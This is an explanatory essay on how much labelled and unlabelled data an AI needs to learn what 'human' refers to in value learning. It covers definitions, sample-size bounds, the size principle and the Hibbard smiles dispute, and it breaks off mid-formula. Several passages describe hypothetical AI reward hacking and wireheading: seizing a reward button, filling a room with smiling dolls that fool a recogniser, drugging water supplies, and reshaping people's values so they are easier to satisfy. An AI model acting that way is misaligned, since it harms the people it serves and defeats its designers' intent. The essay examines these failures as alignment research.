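# How Much Data an AI Needs to Learn What "Human" Refers To

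## The problem of pointing an AI at people

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which the system infers what people value from data, instead of following values that a programmer wrote by hand. The motivation is that, as Sotala observes in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, no satisfactory definition of human values exists, and small errors in a written goal can lead a capable machine to bad results. The best-known technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes behaviour and works out what reward would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and the machine works out behaviour that earns it. Quanta Magazine reported in 2022 that researchers had used the inverse technique to train machines to play video games by watching humans, and to teach robots backflips by asking people which of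 several short clips looked best.

*What is ambitious value learning?*, a 2018 post, describes the most demanding version, in which the AI learns an explicit utility function (a numerical score for every course of events) from human behaviour. The function has to be good enough that an AI maximising it would improve the world for people beyond what they could manage themselves. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that people care about much more than their actions show, so behaviour may provide too little information to learn such a function.

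All of this assumes that human behaviour has already been identified in the data. In a laboratory it usually has, because the data file contains only the moves of the demonstrator, the person holding the joystick. An AI outside the laboratory receives pictures and sounds, and some part of the system has to determine which of them come from a person.

Value learning presupposes an answer to the question "whose values?". In the research literature, that question usually concerns disagreement between groups. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found their definitions of value alignment diverse and often shallow. Its own definition includes balancing the conflicting demands that different groups' values generate. Everyone already recognises the members of these groups as people, but an AI first has to learn which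 of the things around it are people at all. The things a word picks out are its referent, so the AI has to learn the referent of "human", and the question is how it does so and from how much data.

### A robot in a living room

Suppose a household robot has to learn what the family it serves wants. It sees the mother move a knife out of the toddler's reach, a man on television smash plates and laugh, a doll say it is hungry when the toddler squeezes it, and the dog scratch at the kitchen door. All four look like goal-directed behaviour. If the robot treats them all as evidence of the household's values, it will conclude that somebody there enjoys breaking plates and that the doll should be fed.

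The television is a difficult case because it shows a real human being, but he is an actor following a script, he may be long dead, and the object in the room is a screen. The doll has a human shape and speaks English but wants nothing, although the toddler's tenderness towards it is excellent evidence about the toddler. Whether the dog's wants count in their own right is a moral question, and a designer who thinks they count only through the family's affection for the dog must somehow convey that to the robot. The robot can also wrongly exclude a human. If it rules out the doll for being small and lying still, it may rule out a sleeping baby too.

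A little notation makes the dependence plain. Suppose, for simplicity, that the robot assumes a single set of values θ for the household. Write *b* for all the behaviour it has observed, *bᵢ* for the behaviour of object *i*, and *H* for the set of objects that it takes to be human. Treating each object's behaviour as separate evidence, it then reasons

$$P(\theta \mid b, H) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\prod_{i \in H} P(b_i \mid \theta).$$

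The robot can use the data to infer θ only once *H* is specified, and if *H* includes the doll, the doll's request for food enters the product just as the mother's actions do. The robot could treat *H* as uncertain too, and infer it alongside θ. But then it needs a prior about what kinds of things belong in *H*, and evidence about what does. Goodness of fit can't serve as that evidence, because a simple set of wants probably explains the dog better than it explains the mother.

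### Three ways to define "human"

A designer might tell the robot what belongs in *H* by giving it a definition. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* distinguishes three kinds of definition that matter for machine learning.

An *intensional* definition states conditions for membership, as in "bachelors are unmarried males". Plato allegedly defined "human" this way, as a "featherless biped". After Diogenes plucked a chicken and presented it as Plato's man, Plato added "with broad flat nails" to the definition.

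An *extensional* definition lists every member of a category. For "human", that means a register of some eight billion living people. It would have to be updated with every birth, and each entry would need a face or some other identifying feature so that the robot could match it to a body.

We define a word *ostensively* when we point at examples ("she is a human, so is he, but the thing on the sofa is not") and leave the learner to generalise. Children learn many of their concepts this way. On this account, "Socrates is human" means that Socrates fits the category we formed from the examples we met.

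Plato already knew from a lifetime of examples that a plucked chicken was not human, so he changed his phrase to exclude it. The original phrase served only to distinguish humans from the other things an Athenian could expect to meet. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, calls this kind of test a "distinction" as opposed to a definition.

Some writers on alignment loosely use "extensional" to describe teaching by examples. In *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?*, Charlie Steiner treats the examples people show an AI as an extensional definition of satisfying human values. Strictly, this is an ostensive definition, because the AI sees only a few cases and has to identify the rest.

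How much data an AI needs is mainly a question for ostensive definitions, which define a word by pointing at examples. A register needs one entry per person, and a stated condition needs only what it takes to understand its terms. With pointing, the number of examples needed depends on how the learner generalises, and every learner has some prior knowledge. Someone who first meets a dog late in an otherwise normal upbringing already knows a good deal about living, moving creatures and applies it to dogs. Pointing also gives information about the things around the example. A commenter under *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* remarks that a person who points at a dog in the street also lets a child know that the other things nearby are not dogs.

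### Three readings of "learning the referent"

Learning what "human" refers to can mean any of three things, and evidence that an AI has done one of them may be no evidence that it has done another.

The most modest goal is to recognise ordinary people. The robot should count the mother, the toddler and the visitor in the hall as human, but not the doll or the television. Nearly everyone agrees on the right answers, so an experimenter can score the robot against them, and more examples should help.

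Another problem is deciding boundary cases, which are beings or objects whose status as a "human" or "person" is unusual or disputed. Suppose the mother is in early pregnancy and the grandfather has just died, or that decades later the family keeps a running emulation of his brain. The robot may know everything physical about the embryo, the corpse and the emulation and still not know whether to count them, because the people who would supply its labels disagree, and more pictures of embryos would not resolve that disagreement.

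In the most demanding sense, pointing an AI at people means that it tries to satisfy the values of the people it recognises. Recognition alone doesn't ensure this, since a robot could recognise everyone in the house without error and use the skill to sell them things. Steiner makes a general point about teaching AIs, which is that the designers must understand the AI's reasoning well enough to connect it to the motivational system before they turn the AI on. *Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities*, a post from 2026, contrasts AIs that only predict with AIs that have values. An AI that only predicts may find that it has no use for the concept "humans" and model the world directly as atoms, and it can test its predictions against the world to see whether that was a mistake. An AI with values has no such test and can't simply drop the concept, because some concept, or mixture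 of concepts, has to stay in the role of "human" even after it has stopped being useful for prediction. If that is right, success at recognising people is weak evidence about what the AI will continue to care about.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* offers a more hopeful view. It argues that because current AIs have to understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty at a very early stage, those concepts are more likely, though not certain, to end up structuring their motives. It also grants that a system can know what a concept means without being moved by it. It seems fair to extend the argument to "human", which is hardly more obscure than honesty.

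### How researchers have stated the difficulty

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) raise the problem in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what is hard about being an agent that is part of the world it acts on. They start with simpler schemes. If programmers press a reward button whenever the AI does something they like, a clever enough AI will see that seizing the button earns more reward than pleasing the programmers, a failure known as wireheading. The AI could instead judge the expected outcomes of each plan by its current standard of value. A plan to tamper with that standard would then score badly by the standard itself, which removes the incentive to tamper. But the programmers still have to specify the standard, and if the AI has to learn it from what humans want, Demski and Garrabrant ask, "how do we robustly identify 'humans' in the world?" They warn that object recognition that is merely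 decent in the statistical sense could lead back to wireheading.

They cite earlier work by Nate Soares for the mechanism instead of explaining it, but the living room example can illustrate a version of it. Suppose the robot scores each plan by how content the "humans" in the resulting scene would be, using a recogniser that is right about nearly every scene a family produces. A few objects will still fool the recogniser, perhaps a talking doll with a fixed smile. Because such dolls are easy to keep content, a robot that searches hard enough for the highest score will fill the room with them, capturing its reward just as it would by grabbing a button. The argument is conceptual and comes with no experiment or error rate. It applies mainly when an AI acts on the category "human", because the AI then has a reason to seek out the recogniser's mistakes, and much less when it only has to recognise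 the people who happen to walk in. Even with a perfect recogniser, an AI might still try to change people's values into ones that are easier to satisfy.

A commenter under *What is ambitious value learning?* raises the same difficulty. Written descriptions of what we want fail once a machine optimises for them, and the commenter sees no reason why descriptions made through data should do better. An imaginary opponent, "Straw You", replies that handwritten values fail because value is complex, whereas a simple instruction can take in a great deal of data by pointing to all the data of the past. The commenter denies that the instruction is simple, because "Pointing at what the 'human' is is hard." People are also inconsistent, many different goals fit the same actions, and anyone who looks inside the brain instead needs a way to interpret what is there. The commenter concludes that somebody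 has to specify all this and will get it wrong.

According to the reply to the comment, the next four posts in the series make basically these points, except for the one about pointing at the human. The series therefore let that claim stand without arguing for it. The post's idealisation also hides the problem, because it allows infinite computing power and arbitrarily many queries to a human, and whoever sends the queries has already identified the human.

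The objection from "Straw You" is stronger than the name suggests, because people refer to complicated things with short expressions all the time. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI whose goal is to cooperate with "human goals" although it has no full description of them, so its own value function could be much simpler than a human's. The post also raises the question of how to do the pointing. *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (Steiner, 2019) explains that whether a pointer is short depends on the listener. You could use gestures and broken Latin to get an ancient Roman to sort out the horses, because the Roman's brain already holds a rule for horses under a brief label. Conveying potassium-40 would take a long course of instruction, though it is physically simpler than a horse. The dispute therefore depends on the AI's world-model, the internal representation of how its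 surroundings work that it uses for prediction. If that model already contains something close to our category of people, "Straw You" is right that a short instruction can reach it, at least for ordinary people. A short label helps little with boundary cases, because the speakers themselves disagree about what it covers.

Steiner also found a circularity. He had hoped to treat teaching as a cooperative game, in which the AI assumes that another player is trying to point at something and so looks at the moon rather than the finger. But the AI then has to know that the other player is the humans, rather than the whole process that produces its examples, and "doing that specification is itself a reference". He concluded that an AI has to begin by modelling humans, and that designers cannot add reference beforehand as a separate skill. The circularity seems less serious if the AI can begin with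 a rough grasp of who the people are and correct it with later evidence, but Steiner does not show that a rough grasp is enough.

### What an amount of data depends on

A figure such as "a thousand labelled examples" (observations a person has marked as, say, "human" or "not human") means little unless we also know which of the three achievements the examples are meant to produce, and how much error the user will tolerate in what range of situations.

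In a hypothetical example, a recogniser trained on a thousand photographs is right 99% of the time in the family's living room. If the robot classifies 10,000 objects a day there, it gets about 100 of them wrong. Those errors hardly matter if the robot only says good evening, but they matter very much if it consults the recogniser before closing the garage door. Accuracy may also be much lower in a clothes shop full of mannequins, or on a hospital ward where patients lie motionless under sheets. Once the robot chooses plans by their score, average accuracy over ordinary scenes is no longer the relevant measure, because the robot's own choices determine which scenes occur.

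An AI that has read a vast amount about humans can still misclassify a creature if it is told almost nothing about that creature. *Value generalisation 2* reports an informal test of the Plato story on Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic. The description had Diogenes gripping "a small pale fellow" by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human. The model answered that the fellow was clearly a human, and never asked whether he might be a chicken. The post interprets this as a sign that such models do not notice when a description leaves out the central fact. A commenter objected that the comparison is unfair, since an onlooker in Athens could see the whole chicken, whereas a phrase of five tokens (the word-fragments in which a model reads text) carries only about 83 bits. The objection has force, because a single trial in words, with the decisive feature withheld, is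 weak evidence of how well the model would recognise people it could see, though a more careful reader might have asked for a better description.

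## How many labelled examples fix the category

Suppose the mother takes the household robot round the living room and labels herself and the toddler "human" and the doll "not human". The robot starts with several hypotheses about what "human" covers, perhaps "things with faces", "things that talk", "things that move about by themselves" and "members of our species". The doll has a face and talks, so its label rules out the first two. "Things that move about by themselves" remains possible until she labels the dog "not human". The number of labels the robot needs therefore depends on how many hypotheses it starts with and how fast the labels rule out the wrong ones.

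### Eliminating the rivals

Learning theory has a standard result for a learner whose list of hypotheses is finite and contains the truth. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin credit it to Blumer and colleagues, who published it in 1987. The University of Illinois' *Lecture 24* (2025) gives it in this form:

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

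Here 𝓗 is the list of hypotheses, each a candidate for the set *H* of humans, and |𝓗| is the length of the list. The number of labelled examples is *m*, and they must be drawn independently and at random from the situations in which the robot will later work. The error rate the user will tolerate is ε, so ε = 0.01 allows one wrong answer in a hundred. The risk that an unrepresentative sample leaves the robot above that error rate is δ. With at least *m* examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that any hypothesis consistent with every label will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of future cases.

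*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) sets out the short proof in full. A hypothesis is bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad hypothesis agrees with one random labelled example with probability below 1 − ε, and with *m* independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |𝓗| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them agrees with all *m* examples is at most |𝓗|e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for *m* gives the bound. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so doubling that number adds about 69 labels at ε = 0.01, whereas halving the tolerated error rate ε doubles the total number of labels required.

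Setting ε = δ = 0.01 means the user wants to be 99% confident that the error rate is no higher than 1%. If "human" is one of a million concepts the robot has already learned, about 1,850 random labels are enough. If the robot has no such vocabulary, and singling out the concept takes 1,000 bits, the list of candidate concepts has 2^1000 entries and the bound rises to about 69,800 labels.

Plato's "featherless biped" falls between these two. It is a conjunction, a rule that requires some features, forbids others and ignores the rest. With *n* yes/no features there are 3^*n* such rules, as noted in the Wisconsin slides. For 100 features, the bound is about 11,400 labels.

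| What the robot must choose among | Random labels, if one hypothesis is exactly right | Random labels, if none may be | Yes/no questions, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million concepts already learned | 1,850 | 95,600 | 20 |
| Conjunctions of 100 features | 11,400 | 576,000 | 159 |
| Concepts that take 1,000 bits to single out | 69,800 | 3.5 million | 1,000 |

The large numbers in the middle column are for the case where the list may not contain the true hypothesis. The Illinois lecture gives the corresponding bound as (1/2ε²)(ln|𝓗| + ln(2/δ)). With that many labels, every hypothesis's error rate on the sample lies within ε of its true error rate, so the robot can rely on the sample error rates to choose the best hypothesis available, even if none is perfect. This is probably the more realistic case for "human", because it is a strong assumption that the list contains our category exactly,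 and annotators make mistakes, some of them systematic.

The figures for random labels are all sufficient but not always necessary. They hold for any mix of situations and any list of hypotheses of the given length, so a robot could do well with far fewer labels if most of its wrong hypotheses were badly wrong. They also apply only to recognising ordinary people, on whom annotators agree.

The number of labelled examples needed depends mostly on how many candidate concepts the learner starts with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, makes this point in the post *Magical Categories* by counting concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Any way of sorting those images into positive and negative is a possible concept, which makes 2^(2^65,536) concepts. A learner that gave all of them equal weight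 would need a label for every possible image, because the label on one image would give it no information about any other. Learning from examples is possible only because the learner favours some concepts over others before it sees any labels. Unlabelled video and text are the obvious places a robot might get a million ready-made concepts.

### Choosing the examples

Labelling random examples is wasteful because, once the robot has discarded most of its hypotheses, the label for another visitor in the hall will usually be consistent with all those that remain. A robot that can choose its questions needs fewer labels, since a yes/no answer can rule out half the remaining hypotheses, and 20 such answers are enough to narrow a million hypotheses to one.

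The figure of 20 depends on every answer being correct and on there being, at each stage, an object that half the remaining hypotheses classify as human. In an unlucky case, each wrong hypothesis misclassifies only one object, a different one for each hypothesis, so each question eliminates at most one hypothesis.

A teacher who picks examples carefully can also make a few of them enough. Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues tested how far people can take this in *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*. They drew cartoon aliens that varied in eight yes/no features, such as a round body or a dashed left antenna, and made up a word for each feature. Participants saw four aliens. For each word in turn, a "local expert" pointed at the aliens it applied to, and participants wrote down what they thought it meant. They then labelled 30 aliens drawn from the 256 possible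 combinations of features. A control group saw the same four aliens and their descriptions but did the labelling without the word-by-word lesson.

Counting four examples slightly understates the data, because each alien carried eight labels. Participants received 32 labels in all, or four per word. Four yes/no labels can separate at most 16 hypotheses, and eight features with two possible meanings each ("dashed" or "not dashed") make exactly 16. Four labels per word is therefore the minimum needed to tell the hypotheses apart, and it is enough only for someone who already sees an alien as a body with three antennae and three tips.

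The 48 people who had the lesson identified the meanings with 65% accuracy on average. They labelled 40% of the test aliens correctly on all eight features, compared with 20% in the control group. Guessing would get all eight right only once in 256 tries, so the participants had learned a great deal, but many learned much less than the labels made possible.

Sucholutsky and colleagues also tested o1, an OpenAI model that handles images and text and has since been overtaken by newer models. It scored 76% with the lesson and 50% without it. Chance on this measure is 50%, so the scores must be for single features and can't be compared with the 40% for people. Two classifiers trained only on images did no better than chance except on the body's shape and filling. The experimenters take this as a sign that knowledge of language helps. But they had compressed each image to two numbers before training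 the classifiers, which alone may explain why they beat chance on only two features.

None of these learners was tested on cluttered scenes or disputed cases. The experiment supports a narrow claim about recognition, that a few labels can link a word to a feature the learner can already detect.

### Positive examples only

One of the invented words, "yolm", meant that the tip of the right antenna was solid. All four aliens had a solid right tip, so participants never saw an alien that was not yolm, and the labels also fit the meaning "alien". Still, 23 of the 48 participants inferred the correct meaning. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest that these participants expected the word to resemble the other seven and to mean something less trivial than "alien".

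Children face this situation all the time, because adults who teach a word mostly point at things it applies to. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explain how a child can still learn a word from one or a few positive examples, by combining what the examples have in common with prior knowledge of what words are likely to mean. Part of the explanation is the size principle, which Perfors (2014) illustrates with dogs. Someone teaching the word "dog" could choose any breed, so one dalmatian would be a slight coincidence, and three in a row would be a large one. If the word means "dalmatian", three in a row is no coincidence. Three dalmatians are therefore strong evidence for the narrower meaning, even though all three are also dogs.

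The formal version, due to Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, assumes that the examples come at random from the concept itself. Write |*h*| for the number of things that hypothesis *h* covers. The probability of seeing a particular series of *n* examples is then

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

if *h* covers all of them, and zero if it does not. Among the hypotheses that fit, the smallest gains most, and its advantage grows exponentially with *n*.

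A robot that sees only adults can wrongly learn that "human" means "adult human". Suppose adults make up 80% of humans, and the robot sees 20 labelled people, all adults. "Adult human" covers four fifths as many things as "human", so the examples favour it by a factor of (1/0.8)^20, or about 87 to 1. Twenty more adults raise the factor to about 7,500. A strong prior could outweigh the first 20 examples, for instance if the robot started out thinking that a common word was a thousand times more likely to mean "human" than "adult human". One toddler labelled "human" would rule out "adult human".

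The assumption about sampling is more to blame than the formula. Twenty people drawn at random from all of humanity would all be adults only about 1.2% of the time, so a set like this usually comes from someone who took the photographs in an office. The robot then treats where the photographs were taken as evidence about what the word means. It could instead assume that the objects turned up for unrelated reasons and that somebody labelled them afterwards. The 20 adults would then favour neither hypothesis, but the robot could no longer learn anything about "dalmatian" from three dalmatians either. Human behaviour doesn't settle which assumption the robot should make. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when the experiment made random sampling from the category explicit, but still did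 so inconsistently.

### Why more of the same data can fail

The sample-size bound also applies only to situations like those from which the labels came. Yudkowsky stresses that past success carries no statistical guarantee once new cases come from even a slightly different process. He illustrates this with a well-known story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of woods with tanks and 50 without. The network then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken all the tank photographs on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The second 100 photographs didn't reveal the problem because they were taken on the same days as the first.

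The story may well be a fable. Yudkowsky never found an original source, and in the version on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, the tanks appear in sunshine instead. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, reports a better-attested case that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich described to them. His laboratory had made microscope slides of different kinds of bug on different days. A classifier sorted the bugs with remarkable accuracy by using the size of the bubbles in the slides.

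Rare cases are a problem even when the sampling is sound. Suppose that one scene in 100,000 contains a person in a situation new to the robot, such as a diver in an old-fashioned brass helmet. The chance that *m* random scenes include at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*m*, which reaches 95% at about 300,000 labels. With 69,800 labels the chance is about even, and with 1,850 it is below 2%. The bound at ε = 0.01 doesn't guarantee that the robot will recognise these divers, because misclassifying all of them would add only a thousandth of a percentage point to its error rate. Lowering ε to 1 in 100,000 would extend the guarantee to them, but the robot with a million concepts would then need about 1.8 million random labels.

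A designer who knows which cases to look for can test them directly, without an enormous collection of ordinary scenes. For example, 300 photographs of mannequins make an informative test, because a recogniser that is wrong about at least 1% of mannequins has less than a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. The same goes for children, sleeping babies and patients under sheets. But this works only for cases that somebody has thought of, and Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, doubts that designers will think of enough. He finds it entirely plausible that a team would collect scenes of happy people and suffering people but never include a machine that imitates happiness, because it seems too obviously irrelevant to need a label.

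There are also rivals that no quantity of data will separate. For any two hypotheses and any data *d*,

$$\frac{P(h_1\mid d)}{P(h_2\mid d)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}\times\frac{P(d\mid h_1)}{P(d\mid h_2)}.$$

If *h*₁ and *h*₂ give the same probability to every possible observation, the last factor is always 1 and the odds stay at their prior value. Taylor and colleagues describe a milder version, in which an AI learns to put food in a room using feedback from a camera, a scale and a person's approval. An object of the right weight that looks like a sandwich to both the camera and the person would pass every check used in training. A new instrument would expose the fake sandwich, just as a DNA swab would expose an excellent doll. But no instrument could distinguish "human" from "human with an inner life" if a body without an inner life would behave and scan in exactly the same way. The difference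 hardly matters for recognising ordinary people, because both hypotheses pick out the same people.

Labels may not settle boundary cases that nobody had to consider when making them. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal dispute. An AI given a complete and correctly labelled set of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could learn to sort them all without a mistake and still have no information about her case. No ancient Greek was ever on life support, so the considerations that divided people over Schiavo played no part in the labelling, and the AI could not recover them from any number of these labels.

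An AI that acts on a category can also lose track of what its labels refer to after it has learned from them. Soares imagines programmers who train an AI to make diamond, using outcomes labelled by how many carbon atoms bond to four others. The AI then replaces its atomic physics with a nuclear one, in which protons, neutrons and electrons are basic and "carbon atom" no longer appears. Unless it can work out that the labels referred to nuclei with six protons, it may find no diamond anywhere. Soares suggests that the AI could go back to the original training data and reattach the labels whenever its world-model improves, though he thinks the idea needs new theory before anyone could formalise it.

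### Hibbard's smiles

A long-running dispute about these limits concerns Hibbard's (2001) proposal, in *Super-intelligent Machines*, that intelligent machines should have unconditional love for all humans as their basic emotion. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build the result into more complex machines as their innate values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Hibbard himself saw some dangers in this. For example, a machine that maximised average happiness might let the unhappy die, so he proposed a mother's care for each of her children as a better model.

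Soares objects that such a machine, like the robot that fills a room with smiling dolls, would do best by mass-producing cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. He distinguishes the number of human-shaped objects that appear happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. In nearly all human experience, objects that look like happy people are about two metres tall and matter morally, so the examples do not show which of the three quantities the designer cares about. Hibbard's goal rewards only the number. A machine that maximises the number will make the figures small, and the smallest things that can imitate happiness have little moral worth. If the designer forbade animatronics, the machine would turn to the next easiest method, perhaps drugs, and if the designer also forbade drugs, it would turn to the brain's pleasure centres.

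Hibbard had answered a similar objection nine years earlier, when Yudkowsky asked whether an AI of this kind would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In a message to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any living person, which "will certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. He added that he had never suggested using the Army's neural networks, although Yudkowsky had tied his proposal to them. Hibbard also said he had since replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning from the people it already recognises.

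Hibbard's reply is reasonable as a claim about recognition, since a system that sees at least as much as we do should be able to tell a molecular drawing from a face. Yudkowsky responds that telling two things apart differs from knowing which of them the word was meant to cover. He imagines a training set of three smiles labelled positive, along with frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. An AI that later meets a molecular smiley face could count it as a smile or not, and either choice is consistent with every label it has received. No example eliminated the unwanted hypothesis, because there were no molecular smiley faces to label. The AI's choice between the hypotheses depends on its prior, and Hibbard gives no reason to expect that prior to match ours, beyond the general competence of whoever builds the machine.

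A commenter under Yudkowsky's post called the smiley faces one of the stupidest examples he could have picked, and proposed an AI that puts a drug in the water supply to make everyone profoundly content. This is the better example, because the people and their contentment are real and no recogniser has made a mistake. Yudkowsky's post reaches much the same conclusion. Even an AI that had learned exactly what Hibbard calls a smile could, once powerful enough, wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

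Soares states in a footnote that Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledges a different flaw, that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejects the claim about smiling faces and calls it moot. The two sides came to agree that the proposal fails when an AI acts on what it has learned, but they never agreed on whether the AI would have recognised people correctly.

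### Noticing that the labels are ambiguous

If several hypotheses fit the labels, the AI could detect this and request more labels from a person. Taylor and colleagues call the problem of building such an AI inductive ambiguity identification. In the tank story, such an AI would detect that its data contained no tank in sunshine and would request a person's label for one before continuing.

An active learner keeps the hypotheses that have fitted the data well and requests labels for examples on which they disagree. A more cautious method, the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learner, classifies an object only when all its remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it outputs "don't know" and waits for a person to supply the label. Under certain conditions, this limits the number of questions and rules out serious errors. That is useful when a single mistake could do great harm, as it might when a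 robot decides whether to close a garage door.

This caution can require many more labels. A robot that picks its own questions may need 20 of them to settle on one of a million hypotheses. A KWIK learner must take objects in whatever order they appear, and in the worst case each answer eliminates only one hypothesis, so it could ask up to 999,999 times. When Taylor and colleagues wrote their survey, efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple kinds of hypothesis, and the guarantees required one of the hypotheses to be correct. In a variant that relaxed this requirement, the number of labels needed could grow exponentially with the number of features.

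Asking many questions also doesn't help if they are about the wrong thing. Arbital's page distinguishes finding the exact edge of a concept from noticing that the user may have meant a different concept. A classifier that has learned to detect brightness instead of tanks might request labels for random pixel patterns of intermediate brightness. The user would answer "not a tank" each time, and the classifier would learn that tanks need strong sunlight. Similarly, a household robot that has learned "thing with a human face" could spend a week asking about blurred and half-hidden faces without ever asking about a mannequin.

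Soares worries that a system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and reach the question "whether brains are necessary" long after the programmers have lost interest. This order is sensible if the system has only the data to go on. If everyone in the training scenes had a brain and stood in still air, the labels fit "human with a brain" and "human in still air" equally well, and a question about wind may rule out as many of the remaining possibilities as a question about brains. To ask about brains first, the system needs some idea of what people care about, which is part of what it was supposed to learn.

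Soares thinks that a sufficiently refined model of humans might already contain the answer, and that the hard part would be getting the system to use it correctly. In a comment on the Arbital page, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues similarly that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say if shown two ways of classifying a new image, so it needs the motivation to ask more than it needs a greater ability to learn from examples. A current language model seems very unlikely to rank breezes above brains. Claude Fable 5's failure to ask about Plato's chicken fits Christiano's diagnosis better than it fits a shortage of labelled examples, though that was only one trial.

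## What unlabelled video and text can supply

Under the sample-size bound, a household robot that already has a stock of concepts needs far fewer labels to find the one called "human" than a robot that starts without them. A robot can get these concepts from video and text, which exist in enormous quantities and require no labelling.

### Learning by prediction

Self-supervised learning trains a system on unlabelled data. The training procedure hides part of a recording, and the system predicts the hidden part from the rest. Suppose the robot films the living room, and the procedure hides a patch of the picture as the toddler reaches for a cup. The robot will predict the patch better if one of its internal features responds to arms and another to things that arms can lift. After each error, the procedure slightly adjusts the connections inside the system, and such features emerge over millions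 of predictions. Someone can then name the features by labelling examples or supplying captions, which a small extra network uses to learn which features go with the word "human".

The first stage needs no annotators because the recording contains the right answer to every prediction. This stage builds the candidate concepts, but people still have to indicate which one a word means.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe a large system of this kind in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained it at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. The system doesn't predict pixels. One network, the encoder, turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, and a second, the predictor, uses those to estimate the numbers for the missing patches. In slightly simplified notation, training minimises

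$$\left\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y)\right\rVert_1$$

over the missing patches. Here *y* is the full video, *x* is the same video with patches removed, *E* is the encoder, *P* is the predictor, and Δ marks where the gaps are. The targets come from *Ē*, a slowly updated average of the encoder. Without this precaution the encoder could assign the same numbers to every video, which would make the predictions perfect and useless.

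Because the system predicts these numbers instead of pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, and still track a moving object. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a shift away from models built to reconstruct everything.

Assran and colleagues then kept the encoder fixed and trained a small network, called a probe, on labelled data. For one benchmark the labelled data was 100 hours of cooking footage from 45 kitchens, so the ratio of unlabelled to labelled video was about 10,000 to 1. The probe had to predict which of 3,568 possible actions the cook would take one second later. Its five best guesses included the right one 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. A second benchmark, Something-Something v2, has 168 hours of short clips of human movements, a ratio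 of about 6,000 to 1. There the probe named the action correctly 77.3% of the time. A later version of the system, which plans movements for a robot arm, used another 62 hours of unlabelled robot footage.

These ratios understate the amount of labelling. The 168 hours consist of about 168,000 separate clips, so the result does not show that a few labels are enough. Because the labels name actions and objects, the scores are only indirect evidence about recognising people.

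Adding more video does not help indefinitely either. When Assran and colleagues increased the number of clips from 2 million to 22 million, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by one percentage point. In a separate comparison, filtering a large YouTube collection raised accuracy by 1.4 points. The filter kept scenes that resembled four existing datasets, most of them collections of human activity. So although the data was unlabelled, people had shaped it considerably by choosing what to include.

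Video seems to supply something that photographs lack. SigLIP2, a model trained on still images with captions, scored 88.0% at recognising objects in photographs, slightly better than V-JEPA 2's 84.6% at the same resolution. On the clips of human movements, however, SigLIP2 scored only 49.9%, while V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3%. DINOv2, which learned from still images without captions, did about as badly on the clips (50.7%), so the captions can't be the cause. The comparison is rough because the models learned from different data. The result still matters for the household robot, since a good mannequin differs from the mother much more in how it moves than in how it looks in a photograph.

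### One child's recordings

A million hours is about 114 years of continuous footage. Children learn their first words from far less. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a fairly generic network could learn from 61 hours of footage, recorded by a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage provided 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, and covered about 1% of his waking hours.

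The network had two parts. An image encoder had already learned visual features from the child's footage by self-supervision. A language encoder turned each utterance into a list of numbers of the same length as the one for an image. Training then pulled each frame towards the words spoken at that moment and pushed it away from other words. For a batch of *N* frames and their utterances, one half of the quantity to be minimised is

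$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{v_i\cdot u_j/\tau}}$$

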